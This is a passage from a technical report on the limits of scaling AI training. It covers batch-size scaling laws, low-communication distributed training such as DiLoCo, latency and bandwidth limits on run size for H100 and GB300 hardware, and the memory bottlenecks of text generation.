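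The critical size depended mainly on the amount of text. With the text held at about 3 billion tokens, a model ten times larger had a critical size only 22% higher. For a 302-million-parameter model trained on varying amounts of text, the fit was

critical batch = 22.9·D^0.47 tokens.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) used the older definition, different data and a different learning-rate schedule. They found an exponent of 0.462 and also no dependence on model size. This agreement is good evidence that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text, at least in small runs.

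Their results also show how much an oversized batch hurts training when the amount of text is fixed. The table is for a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each update) retuned for each batch size.

| Sequences per batch | Relative number of updates | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 252 | 1 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 1/2 | 2.570 |
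| 1,008 | 1/4 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 1/8 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 1/16 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 1/32 | 2.891 |

The first doubling raises the loss by 0.007 and the last by 0.158. In a separate test with 10.4 billion tokens, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best loss varied by at most 0.001 for batches of 256,000 to a million tokens, and by 0.004 when the range included two million. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens for that amount of text, which is consistent with these results.

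Merrill and colleagues measured how the limit, or critical batch size, changes during a single run. They took saved copies of a model, continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The limit started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This plateau is hard to reconcile with a limit that keeps growing with the amount of text, and Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve would produce the square-root law.

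### Changing the batch during training

If the critical size is small at first, a run can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Developers did this for GPT-3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, among others. Merrill and colleagues tested it by training OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion:

| Sequences per batch | Final loss | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.5486 | – |
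| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5506 | 75% |

Increasing the batch size during training gave the lowest loss and took 43% fewer updates than using the small batch throughout. Using the large batch from the start saved far more updates, and the loss was only 0.002 higher than with the small batch. The model trained with the small batch was best at predicting the correct answers to a set of exam questions, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

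In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for enlarging the batch much later. When they switched from a small batch to a large one, the loss soon fell to the level it would have reached with the large batch from the start. In their theory, the extra noise from the small batches stops affecting the loss soon after the switch. A late switch therefore reaches the same loss in the same number of updates with less text. In tests on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, late switches gave a lower loss than early ones for the same amount of text. A 200-million-parameter model did best when the switch came after about 70% of the text.

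For a fixed amount of text, though, switching to the large batch later means more updates. Wang and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter model to fit the amount of text that should follow the switch as 0.448·D^0.813, where D is the run's total text and both amounts are in billions of tokens. For the example run's 260 trillion tokens, this formula would leave only 4% of the text for the large batch. A run with a three-month deadline may not have time for so many small-batch updates.

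Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the older formula fails during the constant phase. It predicts that a smaller batch always needs less text to reach a given loss, but in their runs smaller batches needed more text once the loss was low enough. They propose two replacements for the critical size: the smallest batch that can reach a given loss at all, and the batch that reaches it with the least text. Both grow as the loss falls.

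In one test, increasing the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens during training gave a lower loss than a fixed batch of 4 million. Both runs used a constant learning rate. Because a larger batch reduces noise much as a lower learning rate does, some of the advantage might disappear if the learning rate fell during both runs.

### Time per update in the example run

Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 140 million tokens for the example run, which trains on 260 trillion tokens. The table compares this with smaller batches, assuming a 90-day run on 2.4 million GPUs.

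| Tokens per update | Updates | Time per update | Tokens per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65 million | 0.12 seconds | 2 |
| 16 million | 16 million | 0.48 seconds | 7 |
| 136 million | 1.9 million | 4.1 seconds | 56 |

With the eight-stage zero-bubble pipeline described earlier, the largest batch would allow about 1,100 copies of the model, each spread over 2,200 GPUs. A batch of 16 million tokens would allow only 130 copies. By the formula's definition, the largest batch needs 20% more text than a small one to reach the same loss. A batch five times larger would need a third as many updates as the largest batch, but 1.67 times as much text.

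Updates would be shorter on average if the batch had to start small. If the batch size followed the formula during training, the run would need 3.6 million updates, averaging 2.2 seconds each. If Merrill and colleagues' plateau of 17 million tokens also applied to much longer runs, updates would average at most half a second.

All these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The formula was fitted to runs of at most about 25 billion tokens, and the example run uses 10,000 times as many. If the exponent were 0.05 lower or higher and the fit stayed the same at 25 billion tokens, the critical batch size for the example run would be 86 million or 215 million tokens. Large commercial runs have not clearly tested the limit. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a critical size of 36 million tokens, but Meta stopped at 16 million. Fan and colleagues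 used batches of 101 million tokens in their speed tests, but did not measure how well the model learned.

Laws for the optimal batch, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text, show how quickly such predictions diverge. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the training text into batch size M and number of updates K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

The third term is the penalty for small, noisy batches, and the fourth is the penalty for too few updates. For a fixed amount of text, a larger batch lowers the third term but raises the fourth. Minimising the sum gives an optimal batch of 0.667·D^0.566 tokens. Schaipp lists this result alongside Bergsma and colleagues' law for the optimal batch and one that DeepSeek published in 2024. The next table extrapolates all three, assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens for Bergsma and colleagues' law.

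| Law | Optimal batch for 100 billion tokens | Optimal batch for 260 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | 1.0 million | 21 million |
| Schaipp | 1.1 million | 96 million |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 million | 710 million |

The three laws' predictions differ by a factor of about 3 at 100 billion tokens and 34 at the size of the example run. Estimates from a single dataset can also vary widely. Schaipp fitted a simple power law to the best batch sizes in one set of runs, which implied a batch of 120 million tokens for the example run. Leaving out the longest run for each model size reduced this to 35 million. A critical batch size of 140 million tokens is plausible, but the evidence is consistent with anything from tens of millions to several hundred million.

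Small errors in the batch size matter less. Schaipp estimates that batches within a fourfold range waste at most 5% of the compute.

Developers also have some control over the limit on batch size. The limit grows with the amount of training text, so a smaller model trained on more text can use a larger batch. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter did better for their compute and training time than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This comparison assumes that training time per token grows in proportion to model size. If enough GPUs could share the larger model to make each update just as fast, the larger model would finish sooner because it needs fewer updates.

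The usable batch size also depends on the optimiser. All the laws above come from runs with Adam or its close variant AdamW. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each weight matrix's update so that it has a similar size in every direction. Schaipp cites a 2025 study showing that Muon allows larger batches, but leaves Muon's effect on the three-term law to future work.

### Synchronising across data centres

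At about 5 gigawatts, the example run might have to be split among several sites. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites would have to combine their gradients at every update. The gradient for 13 trillion parameters takes up 26 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. With two sites and 4.1 seconds per update, each site would have to send the other about 50 terabits per second, even if the transfer could continue throughout the update. With eight sites in a ring, each would have to send 88 terabits per second. With batches of 4 million tokens, two sites would each have to send 1,700 terabits per second.

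The network links of 63 GB300s can together carry 50 terabits per second, so this is a small amount of traffic for a cluster. Carrying it over hundreds of kilometres, however, requires a great deal of dedicated optical fibre. The delay from distance is a smaller problem. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through fibre and back, which is 1% of a 4.1-second update but a third of a 0.12-second one.

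### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites synchronise. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and reaches 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. It has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. DiLoCo treats this average as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, which also uses the direction of earlier changes. Both sites then continue from the same new weight. This gives better models than averaging the weights to 0.92.

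The method reduces total traffic by a factor of about H, but each site must still complete its steps one after another. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that more steps between synchronisations make the result worse, because the copies drift further apart and their average becomes a poorer estimate of the best update.

DiLoCo also sends all its data in bursts, so the sites still need fast links. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. The experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) used 24 fragments and sent one at each step. With this schedule and 4.1 seconds per update, each site in the example run would send about 2 terabits per second. The transfer can continue while the GPUs calculate the next two steps.

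*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of this work (Douillard, 2026), gives a larger reduction in bandwidth for a simulated run across eight data centres, from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Sending each fragment only every 24 steps explains a factor of 24. Much of the rest probably comes from spreading each transfer over a longer time.

### What rare synchronisation costs

Douillard and colleagues compared models on benchmarks as well as loss. The table shows the models' average scores on text and image tests for runs without hardware failures.

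| Model | Training tokens | Ordinary data parallelism, text and images | Decoupled DiLoCo, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 128 billion | 60.1 and 46.4 | 60.6 and 46.2 |
| 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 70.1 and 58.7 | 69.8 and 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 and 54.9 | 67.9 and 55.1 |

The 2-billion-parameter run started with four groups of chips, and the other two used eight. The differences are at most half a point, and neither method is consistently ahead. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 141 billion tokens also matched ordinary training. DiLoCo therefore does no visible harm at these sizes, although benchmarks could miss a small rise in loss. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored 35.4% on school mathematics, against 23.8% for the ordinary model, but 18.6% against 21.4% on a general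 knowledge test. Such large swings in opposite directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to detect a small difference.

Douillard and colleagues say that DiLoCo performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow. They also cite a 2025 study in which another group's version of DiLoCo produced worse models, so the result depends on the details of the method.

### Newer versions of DiLoCo

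Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo sends fragments to a central program that can combine them as soon as one group of chips has sent its fragments. If there is time to spare, the program waits briefly for other groups. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, combining results without this wait reduced the average image score from 37.6 to 25.7. With the wait, the score was 37.0 and the chips still had no idle time.

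This design also helps with hardware failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 2.4 million chips, the number the example run needs, and assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so one would fail about every 13 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism did useful work 18% of the time, or 40% if it could continue on the remaining chips. With 16 independent groups, the figure was 86%. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so they did not test whether the software would work on millions.

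Other researchers are trying to remove the wait for synchronisation without letting the model's copies diverge. Delayed DiLoCo applies each average one round late, which worsens training. Eager DiLoCo corrects for this by mixing in each site's own latest change, but the copies then receive different updates. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the model. While the GPUs train one version, the network averages the changes to the other, and then the two swap roles. All sites therefore have the same weights after each synchronisation. LACCO reached a lower loss than the delayed and eager methods, but the largest model tested had only 500 million parameters and 16 copies.

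*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) allows small differences between copies of the model and limits them with approximate averaging. Its loss was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it, and the GPUs spent less time waiting.

### The largest runs

Google DeepMind has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have been over the same kind of connection. The largest model trained with this type of method appears to be Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet.

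The example run's model would have about 180 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B. The best evidence on quality comes from much smaller runs. Douillard and colleagues compared 5-billion-parameter models, each trained with about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/670,000 of the example run's compute.

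## Calculating the largest possible training run

Adding GPUs speeds up a training run efficiently only while each one has enough work to keep it busy during data transfers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this to calculate two limits on the size of a run that must finish in a fixed time. Beyond the utilisation cliff, GPUs spend more of their time waiting for data, so each further gain in speed takes a disproportionate number of them. Beyond the latency wall, no number of GPUs can finish the run in time, because the sequential steps take too long. For a three-month run on 2024 H100 servers, they put the cliff at about 2×10^28 FLOP, the size of the example run, and the wall at about 2×10^31 FLOP.

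### A simplified network

The calculation replaces the transformer with a stack of L identical blocks. Each block has two weight matrices, one that widens a token's vector from d to f numbers and one that narrows it again, so a dense model has N = 2Ldf parameters. In the sparse version, each block has E pairs of matrices and a router sends each token to one pair. The calculation counts the attention weight matrices as part of these blocks, assuming that the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, as they do in some models. It leaves out attention scores, the embedding and output layers, and small steps such as normalisation.

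Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to fall short of their results. They assume that GPUs never fail and always run at constant speed, that memory can hold every activation, that routing is perfectly even, and that most transfers overlap with arithmetic. They also allow text to be split into pieces shorter than a sequence without counting the extra attention traffic. Their assumption about batch size is more cautious, and it matters more than any of these.

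### The latency wall

The wall follows from counting the steps that must happen one after another:

1. A token passes through L blocks and the gradient comes back through them. Each block has two multiplications in sequence in each direction, which makes 4L per update. (The multiplications for weight gradients can run at the same time as others.)
2. If a multiplication and the exchange of its result take at least t_L, an update takes at least 4L·t_L.
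3. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With b tokens per batch, that is 20N/b updates.
4. The whole run therefore takes at least 80N·L·t_L/b. Setting this equal to the available time t_train gives the largest possible model, N = b·t_train/(80L·t_L).
5. Training that model takes 120N² FLOP.

The result is

largest run = (3/160) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)² FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set b to 4 million tokens, L to 100 and t_L to 9 microseconds, which allows 4.5 microseconds for starting a kernel and about the same for the network. Each update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a 90-day run can fit at most 2.2 billion updates. The largest model that can be trained in that time has 430 trillion parameters, and training it takes 2.2×10^31 FLOP.

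Everything inside the bracket is squared. Doubling the batch size or the length of the run, or halving the depth or the latency, doubles the size of the largest model. That model also needs twice as much text, so its training compute quadruples. If any of these inputs is off by a factor of three, the compute estimate is off by a factor of about ten. The authors trust their estimate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

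With the same batch of 4 million tokens, the example run has 0.12 seconds for each update, which is 33 times the minimum, so latency does not prevent the run.

The value of t_L is uncertain. A single message over InfiniBand takes about 1 microsecond, but an all-reduce among eight GPUs on NVLink typically takes about 10 microseconds. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, adds that the delay of a common tree-shaped all-reduce grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, although a different network layout could avoid this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the lowest value that anything like present technology could reach is about 0.9 microseconds, since that is only several times the delay of reading from HBM. Reaching it would move the wall up a hundredfold.

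### The utilisation cliff

A run can use the most GPUs when each has the smallest piece of work that still keeps it busy. Let that piece be a w×w block of weights multiplied by n tokens. Three ways of dividing the work then set the number of GPUs:

- The pipeline can have one stage per block, which gives L stages.
- Tensor parallelism can cut each matrix into df/w² blocks.
- A zero-bubble pipeline with L stages needs about 2L microbatches of n tokens, so the batch is enough for b/(2Ln) copies of the model.

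Multiplying these together gives bN/(4L·w²n) GPUs. If each GPU does F FLOP per second, the largest run that keeps them all busy is

(1/1,920) × (b/L × F·t_train/(w²n))² FLOP.

Latency sets one lower limit on w and n, because a multiplication of 2w²n FLOP must last at least t_L to keep the GPU from waiting. Substituting this limit gives exactly a ninth of the latency wall, or 2.5×10^30 FLOP, which the paper rounds to 3×10^30. The factor of nine comes from the pipeline schedule. To stay busy, each GPU performs six multiplications for each of 2L microbatches, or 12L in sequence instead of 4L, so the largest model is a third the size.

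Bandwidth sets another limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a whole eight-GPU server as one large GPU, because the network between servers is the narrowest link. For each piece of work, a server does 12w²n FLOP in the forward and backward passes together and receives 8wn numbers from other servers. If the network delivers B numbers per second, the two take equal time when

w = 2F/(3B).

The number of tokens, n, depends on memory bandwidth. For every microbatch, the server reads the running total of each weight's gradient from HBM and writes it back. With a memory bandwidth of M numbers per second, these transfers take as long as the arithmetic when n = F/M.

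| System | w | n | Largest efficient run, bandwidth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 server | 26,700 | 278 | 1×10^27 FLOP |
| A100 server | 16,700 | 401 | 3×10^28 FLOP |
| H100 server | 26,400 | 591 | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| H100 server in a SuperPOD | 5,900 | 16 | 1×10^34 FLOP |

Combining the formulas shows that the limit is proportional to B⁴M²/F⁴. If a new chip doubles arithmetic speed and leaves the links and memory unchanged, the limit falls to a sixteenth. The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its servers are 3.2 times as fast at arithmetic, but their network is only twice as fast.

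NVIDIA's SuperPOD extends NVLink to other servers, giving each server 4.5 times the bandwidth. The blocks of weights can then be small enough to stay in SRAM along with their gradients. HBM traffic no longer matters, and n can fall to 16, about the fewest tokens that keep tensor cores supplied. Bandwidth would allow 10^34 FLOP, so latency becomes the tighter limit, at about 3×10^30 FLOP.

"Cliff" is a slightly misleading name, because training speed can continue to rise beyond it. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the speed would take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many GPUs. When latency is the bottleneck, adding GPUs does not speed up training.

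### What the simulations found

The formulas leave out many details, so the two researchers also wrote a simulator. For a run of a given size, it calculates the model's shape and batch size, tries every way of dividing the work, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The simulator combines their timing model for a single GPU with the different speeds of NVLink and InfiniBand. They defined the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

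| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3×10^27 | 2×10^27 |
| A100 | 3×10^28 | 2×10^29 |
| H100 | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |
| H100, all latencies divided by ten | 1×10^29 | 7×10^28 |
| H100, NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4×10^29 | 7×10^29 |
| H100, both changes | 5×10^31 | 1×10^32 |
| H100, unlimited network bandwidth and low latency | 9×10^31 | 6×10^32 |

For dense models, lower latency raises the threshold 5-fold and faster links raise it 20-fold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold. With only one improvement, the run soon meets the other limit. (The paper's conclusion is more cautious and expects at most a hundredfold gain from better interconnects.)

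The best layout also depends on the bottleneck. If it is memory bandwidth, tensor parallelism does well because it can split matrices along two dimensions. If it is network bandwidth, pipeline parallelism is best in small clusters and tensor parallelism in large ones. If it is latency, data parallelism is best because it incurs delays only twice per batch instead of several times per layer.

In the simulator, the batch size starts at 4 million tokens for a run of 3×10^23 FLOP and grows with the sixth root of compute. A dense run of 2×10^28 FLOP has a batch of 27 million tokens and about 590 blocks. That is 45,000 tokens per block, close to the 40,000 in the hand calculation, which explains why the two methods agree closely.

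The thresholds for sparse models rest on a weaker assumption. The formula divides the limit by E because each expert receives fewer tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the usable batch grows with the square root of E, which cancels out this division, but they had no measurements to support that assumption.

### The same calculation for current racks

The paper predates the GB300, so the figures in the next table are this report's own calculations. They are based on the paper's formulas, with a 72-GPU rack counted as one node. The dense 16-bit speed comes from SemiAnalysis, and the memory and network bandwidths come from NVIDIA.

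| 16-bit numbers | H100 server | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, FLOP/s | 7.9×10^15 | 1.8×10^17 |
| Network, numbers per second | 2.0×10^11 | 3.6×10^12 |
| Memory, numbers per second | 1.3×10^13 | 2.9×10^14 |
| w | 26,400 | 33,300 |
| n | 591 | 625 |
| Bandwidth limit, FLOP | 1.9×10^28 | 3.4×10^30 |

The limit rises about 180-fold, mostly because the node is larger. A node with nine times as many GPUs has nine times the arithmetic, memory and network, which raises the limit 81-fold under the formula. Changes in the chip and its links account for the remaining factor of 2.2.

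Treating the rack as one GPU works only if NVLink is fast enough within the rack, and it barely is. By the same formula, each GPU's block needs sides of at least 3,700 for NVLink to keep up, and dividing the rack's block among 72 GPUs gives sides of about 3,900.

The bandwidth limit could be much higher, because the weights might fit in SRAM. A rack would have to hold two blocks of weights and their gradients, which take 8.9 gigabytes. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* gives 126 megabytes for the shared cache of the closely related GB200, or 9.1 gigabytes for 72 GPUs. Each of the 160 SMs in the GB300's chip also has 256 kilobytes of tensor memory. If each has 256 kilobytes of shared memory too, as in the B200, the rack has about 15 gigabytes of SRAM including the cache. With n reduced to 16, bandwidth would allow 5×10^33 FLOP.

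Latency is then the tighter limit, at 2.5×10^30 FLOP, or 125 times the example run. A run of that size would need about 130 million GB300s at their full 16-bit speed, drawing 270 gigawatts. Chips and electricity would run out long before latency became a problem.

This result depends on 16-bit arithmetic. In FP8, the chip is twice as fast, but GPUs still exchange activations and gradients in 16 bits. The bandwidth limit falls to 2×10^29 FLOP, and the weights and gradients no longer fit in SRAM. Larger runs would gradually lose the advantage of FP8, though they would still be at least as fast as in BF16.

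A more serious problem is that n is only 625 tokens, less than a tenth of a typical training sequence. If every rack had to process whole sequences of 8,192 tokens, the limit would fall by a factor of (8,192/625)², or 172, to 2×10^28 FLOP, the size of the example run. Context parallelism can split sequences among racks, but the formulas omit the traffic it adds. The example run is well below the limit only if attention can be split among racks with little added traffic or the batch can be larger than 4 million tokens.

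### What a larger batch changes

The batch-size law of Zhang and colleagues gives a batch of 136 million tokens for the example run, 34 times the 4 million used so far. At the same depth, this raises all the limits by a factor of 34², or about 1,160.

But larger models usually have more layers, which offsets part of the gain. The next table gives the limits, in FLOP, when depth grows with model size according to the trend that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found in earlier models. The middle column keeps the batch at 17 million tokens, the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured. In the last column, the batch grows with the amount of text.

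| Limit | 4 million tokens, 100 layers | 17 million tokens, growing depth | Growing batch and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, bandwidth | 1.9×10^28 | 3.2×10^28 | 8×10^30 |
| GB300 racks, bandwidth | 3.4×10^30 | 1.9×10^30 | 5×10^33 |
| Latency, GPUs still busy | 2.5×10^30 | 1.5×10^30 | 3×10^33 |
| Latency wall | 2.2×10^31 | 8.5×10^30 | 5×10^34 |

If the plateau holds, the limits for current racks are slightly lower than under the original assumptions. If the law holds, they are more than a thousand times higher, which is too large for anyone to power. But the law would have to hold very far outside its range. At 3×10^33 FLOP, it implies batches of 2.3 billion tokens and a model with 1,550 layers.

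This law appeared a few days before the original paper. When Epoch AI ran the full simulator with it, the cliff for H100s moved from 2×10^28 to 3×10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI used a constant of 17.75 in the law, while later papers use 22.9. With 17.75, the formula gives 4×10^30 FLOP, close to the simulator's result.

Other batch-size laws give very different limits. Schaipp lists published laws for the optimal batch size, with exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. When depth grows as before, the lowest exponent, from Bergsma and colleagues, gives a latency limit of 1.5×10^31 FLOP for busy GPUs, and the highest, from DeepSeek, gives one near 10^38. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a DeepSeek law in their simulator and got 3×10^33 FLOP for H100s, which they consider rather optimistic. They note that a run of 3×10^36 FLOP would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so at such sizes the formula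 shows only that data movement would not be the obstacle.

Choosing a cautious batch size lowers the limits for the same reason. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes runs that kept the batch size at least 20% below the critical size for safety. In a very large run, a 20% margin would lower every limit by 36%.

### Wide models and deep models

Depth matters as much as batch size, and there is less evidence about it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how a model's quality depends on its balance of width and depth. They therefore fitted a trend to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained:

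L ≈ 3.67 × (N/10^6)^0.27.

The formula describes what developers did, and Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether it was the best choice. It still fits recent models if N counts only active parameters. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, the formula gives 68 layers, and the model has 61. The 2-trillion-parameter model of Fan and colleagues has 130 billion active parameters and 164 layers, but that total counts attention and expert layers separately. Counted as pairs, there are 82, and the formula gives 88.

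The example run's 13 trillion parameters would need about 305 layers, which lowers the limits by a factor of nine compared with 100 layers. With 305 layers, a batch of 16 million tokens and whole sequences on each rack, the bandwidth limit for GB300s is 3.4×10^28 FLOP, just above the example run's compute.

Developers could instead choose a wider model with fewer layers. With layers of the usual proportions, a 13-trillion-parameter model would be about 59,000 wide if it had 305 layers and about 104,000 wide if it had 100. The shallower model has about a third as many sequential steps, and its larger matrices are easier to divide, but it is not known how good the model would be. Epoch AI considers keeping depth constant a less plausible way around the limits than enlarging the batch.

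Assuming only two sequential multiplications per layer is also generous. In a standard transformer, the feed-forward network cannot start until attention finishes, so each layer has at least four sequential multiplications by weights. Counting four would double the minimum time per update and lower the latency wall to a quarter of its value, about 6×10^30 FLOP with the original inputs.

### Run length, training text and failures

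Extending a training run from three months to six would quadruple the limits, although reaching the new limit would also take twice as many GPUs. Epoch AI says that runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software become outdated and nobody wants to release an obsolete model. In separate work on the longest sensible run, Epoch AI uses trends in hardware, algorithms and budgets to account for this obsolescence. The faster hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow, the sooner a run that starts later overtakes one already under way.

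The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter matters less. At a fixed batch size, the limits are inversely proportional to the ratio, so 10 tokens per parameter would double them and 40 would halve them. Llama 3.1 405B used about 39. Training on more text also allows a larger batch, which by the law of Zhang and colleagues would recover about half of what the higher ratio loses. Training on less text than the optimum wastes compute, and Epoch AI does not consider it a plausible way past the wall.

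Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave failures out of their calculations, describing them as difficult but probably manageable with a million GPUs or more. In the formulas, losing time to failures is equivalent to shortening the run. If training makes progress 80% of the time, the limits fall to 64% of their calculated values. This reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about batch size, provided the run can keep going. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1 405B, a run with 130 million GPUs would have a failure about every 1.4 seconds.

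### Other optimisers

An optimiser that makes good use of larger batches would raise the limits directly. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, so each update can achieve more. But computing the full curvature is impractical for a large model, and estimates of it can be noisy or even negative. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave open whether such methods will become practical for the largest runs.

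Muon, which developers already use, is a more modest step in this direction. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. With Muon, the batch was 25 million tokens, twice that of the AdamW baseline. The law of Zhang and colleagues, fitted to runs with Adam, gives 10 million for this amount of text. When the batch started small and grew early in training, Muon reached a lower loss and better benchmark scores than AdamW. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which Muon's critical batch size depends on the variance of the gradients and on the optimiser's settings.

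Doubling the batch size would quadruple the limits, which is useful but small compared with the gaps between the batch-size laws. Muon also adds steps to each update. Fan and colleagues ran 16 rounds of matrix multiplication on each weight matrix at every update, and GPUs that hold parts of the same matrix have to exchange data during these rounds. The rounds can run on different layers at the same time, so they add much less delay than the passes through the network.

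### Later work and real networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) released the model as a public tool a few weeks after the paper, in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, and describe it as a simulation of training under ideal conditions. A later Epoch AI study of much slower links, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest current models, but that developers training this way are unlikely to gather enough computing power to match them this decade.

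The original numbers are still cited without revision. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) repeats both 2×10^28 and 2×10^31 FLOP, although 2×10^28 applies to servers with eight H100s. The wall comes when an update takes less time than 400 multiplications and exchanges in sequence. This is much earlier than the point the paper describes, where an update takes less time than a message between nodes.

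Real clusters can perform worse than the model predicts because of factors it leaves out. *When Scaling Fails* (2026), a study of production clusters, reports that training jobs often scale well to a small number of servers and then stop gaining speed. Peak bandwidth explains only part of this plateau. The rest comes from interactions among collective operations, network layout and GPU placement, and from other jobs sharing the same links. The simulator cannot predict such a plateau because it gives each level of the network a fixed speed and mostly ignores the layout.

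## Memory limits when a model generates text

In training, a GPU can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, each new token depends on the previous ones, so the GPUs have to produce the tokens of an answer one at a time. For every token, they read the active weights from HBM again, along with the keys and values of the earlier tokens, which attention needs. Software keeps these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, because recomputing them at every step would take far longer. The GPUs can process a prompt all at once, much as in training. This stage is called prefill, and the token-by-token stage is called decoding.

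### One user on 20 GPUs

Suppose a dense model has 1.6 trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each. The weights alone fill the HBM of 20 H100s. If each GPU holds a twentieth of every matrix, all 20 can read their shares at the same time. Generating one token takes 3.2×10^12 FLOP. At rounded speeds of 3×10^15 FLOP/s and 3 TB/s per GPU, the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds. The GPUs therefore use about 0.2% of their peak arithmetic speed.

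That arithmetic speed is too high for dense matrices. It is close to the sparse peak that NVIDIA's datasheet lists for the slower PCIe card, which has only 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The server version has a dense peak of 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. With those figures, the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds and reading from memory takes 24 milliseconds, so utilisation is 0.3%. The correction changes little, and a single user would still get at most 42 tokens per second.

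### What batching repairs

The GPUs can generate text for many users at once, reading the weights only once per step for all of them. In this example, with about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch to reach that point, because each expert handles only some of the tokens.

But every user has a separate KV cache. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and for each token, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At 8 bits per number, that is 258 kilobytes per token, or 26 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. The next table is for the example model with caches of this size, running on 40 H100s with half their memory reserved for caches. It leaves out communication and the arithmetic of attention itself.

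| Users | Context per user | Reading weights and caches | Arithmetic | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 12 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10,000 tokens | 14 ms | 4 ms | 29% |
| 620 | 10,000 tokens | 24 ms | 25 ms | 100% |
| 62 | 100,000 tokens | 24 ms | 2.5 ms | 10% |

A large enough batch keeps the tensor cores busy when contexts are short, but when contexts are long, 62 users fill the memory. More memory would raise utilisation only a little, because each extra user adds 0.19 milliseconds of cache reading and 0.04 milliseconds of arithmetic. Utilisation could not exceed the ratio of arithmetic time to reading time, 21%, with any number of users.

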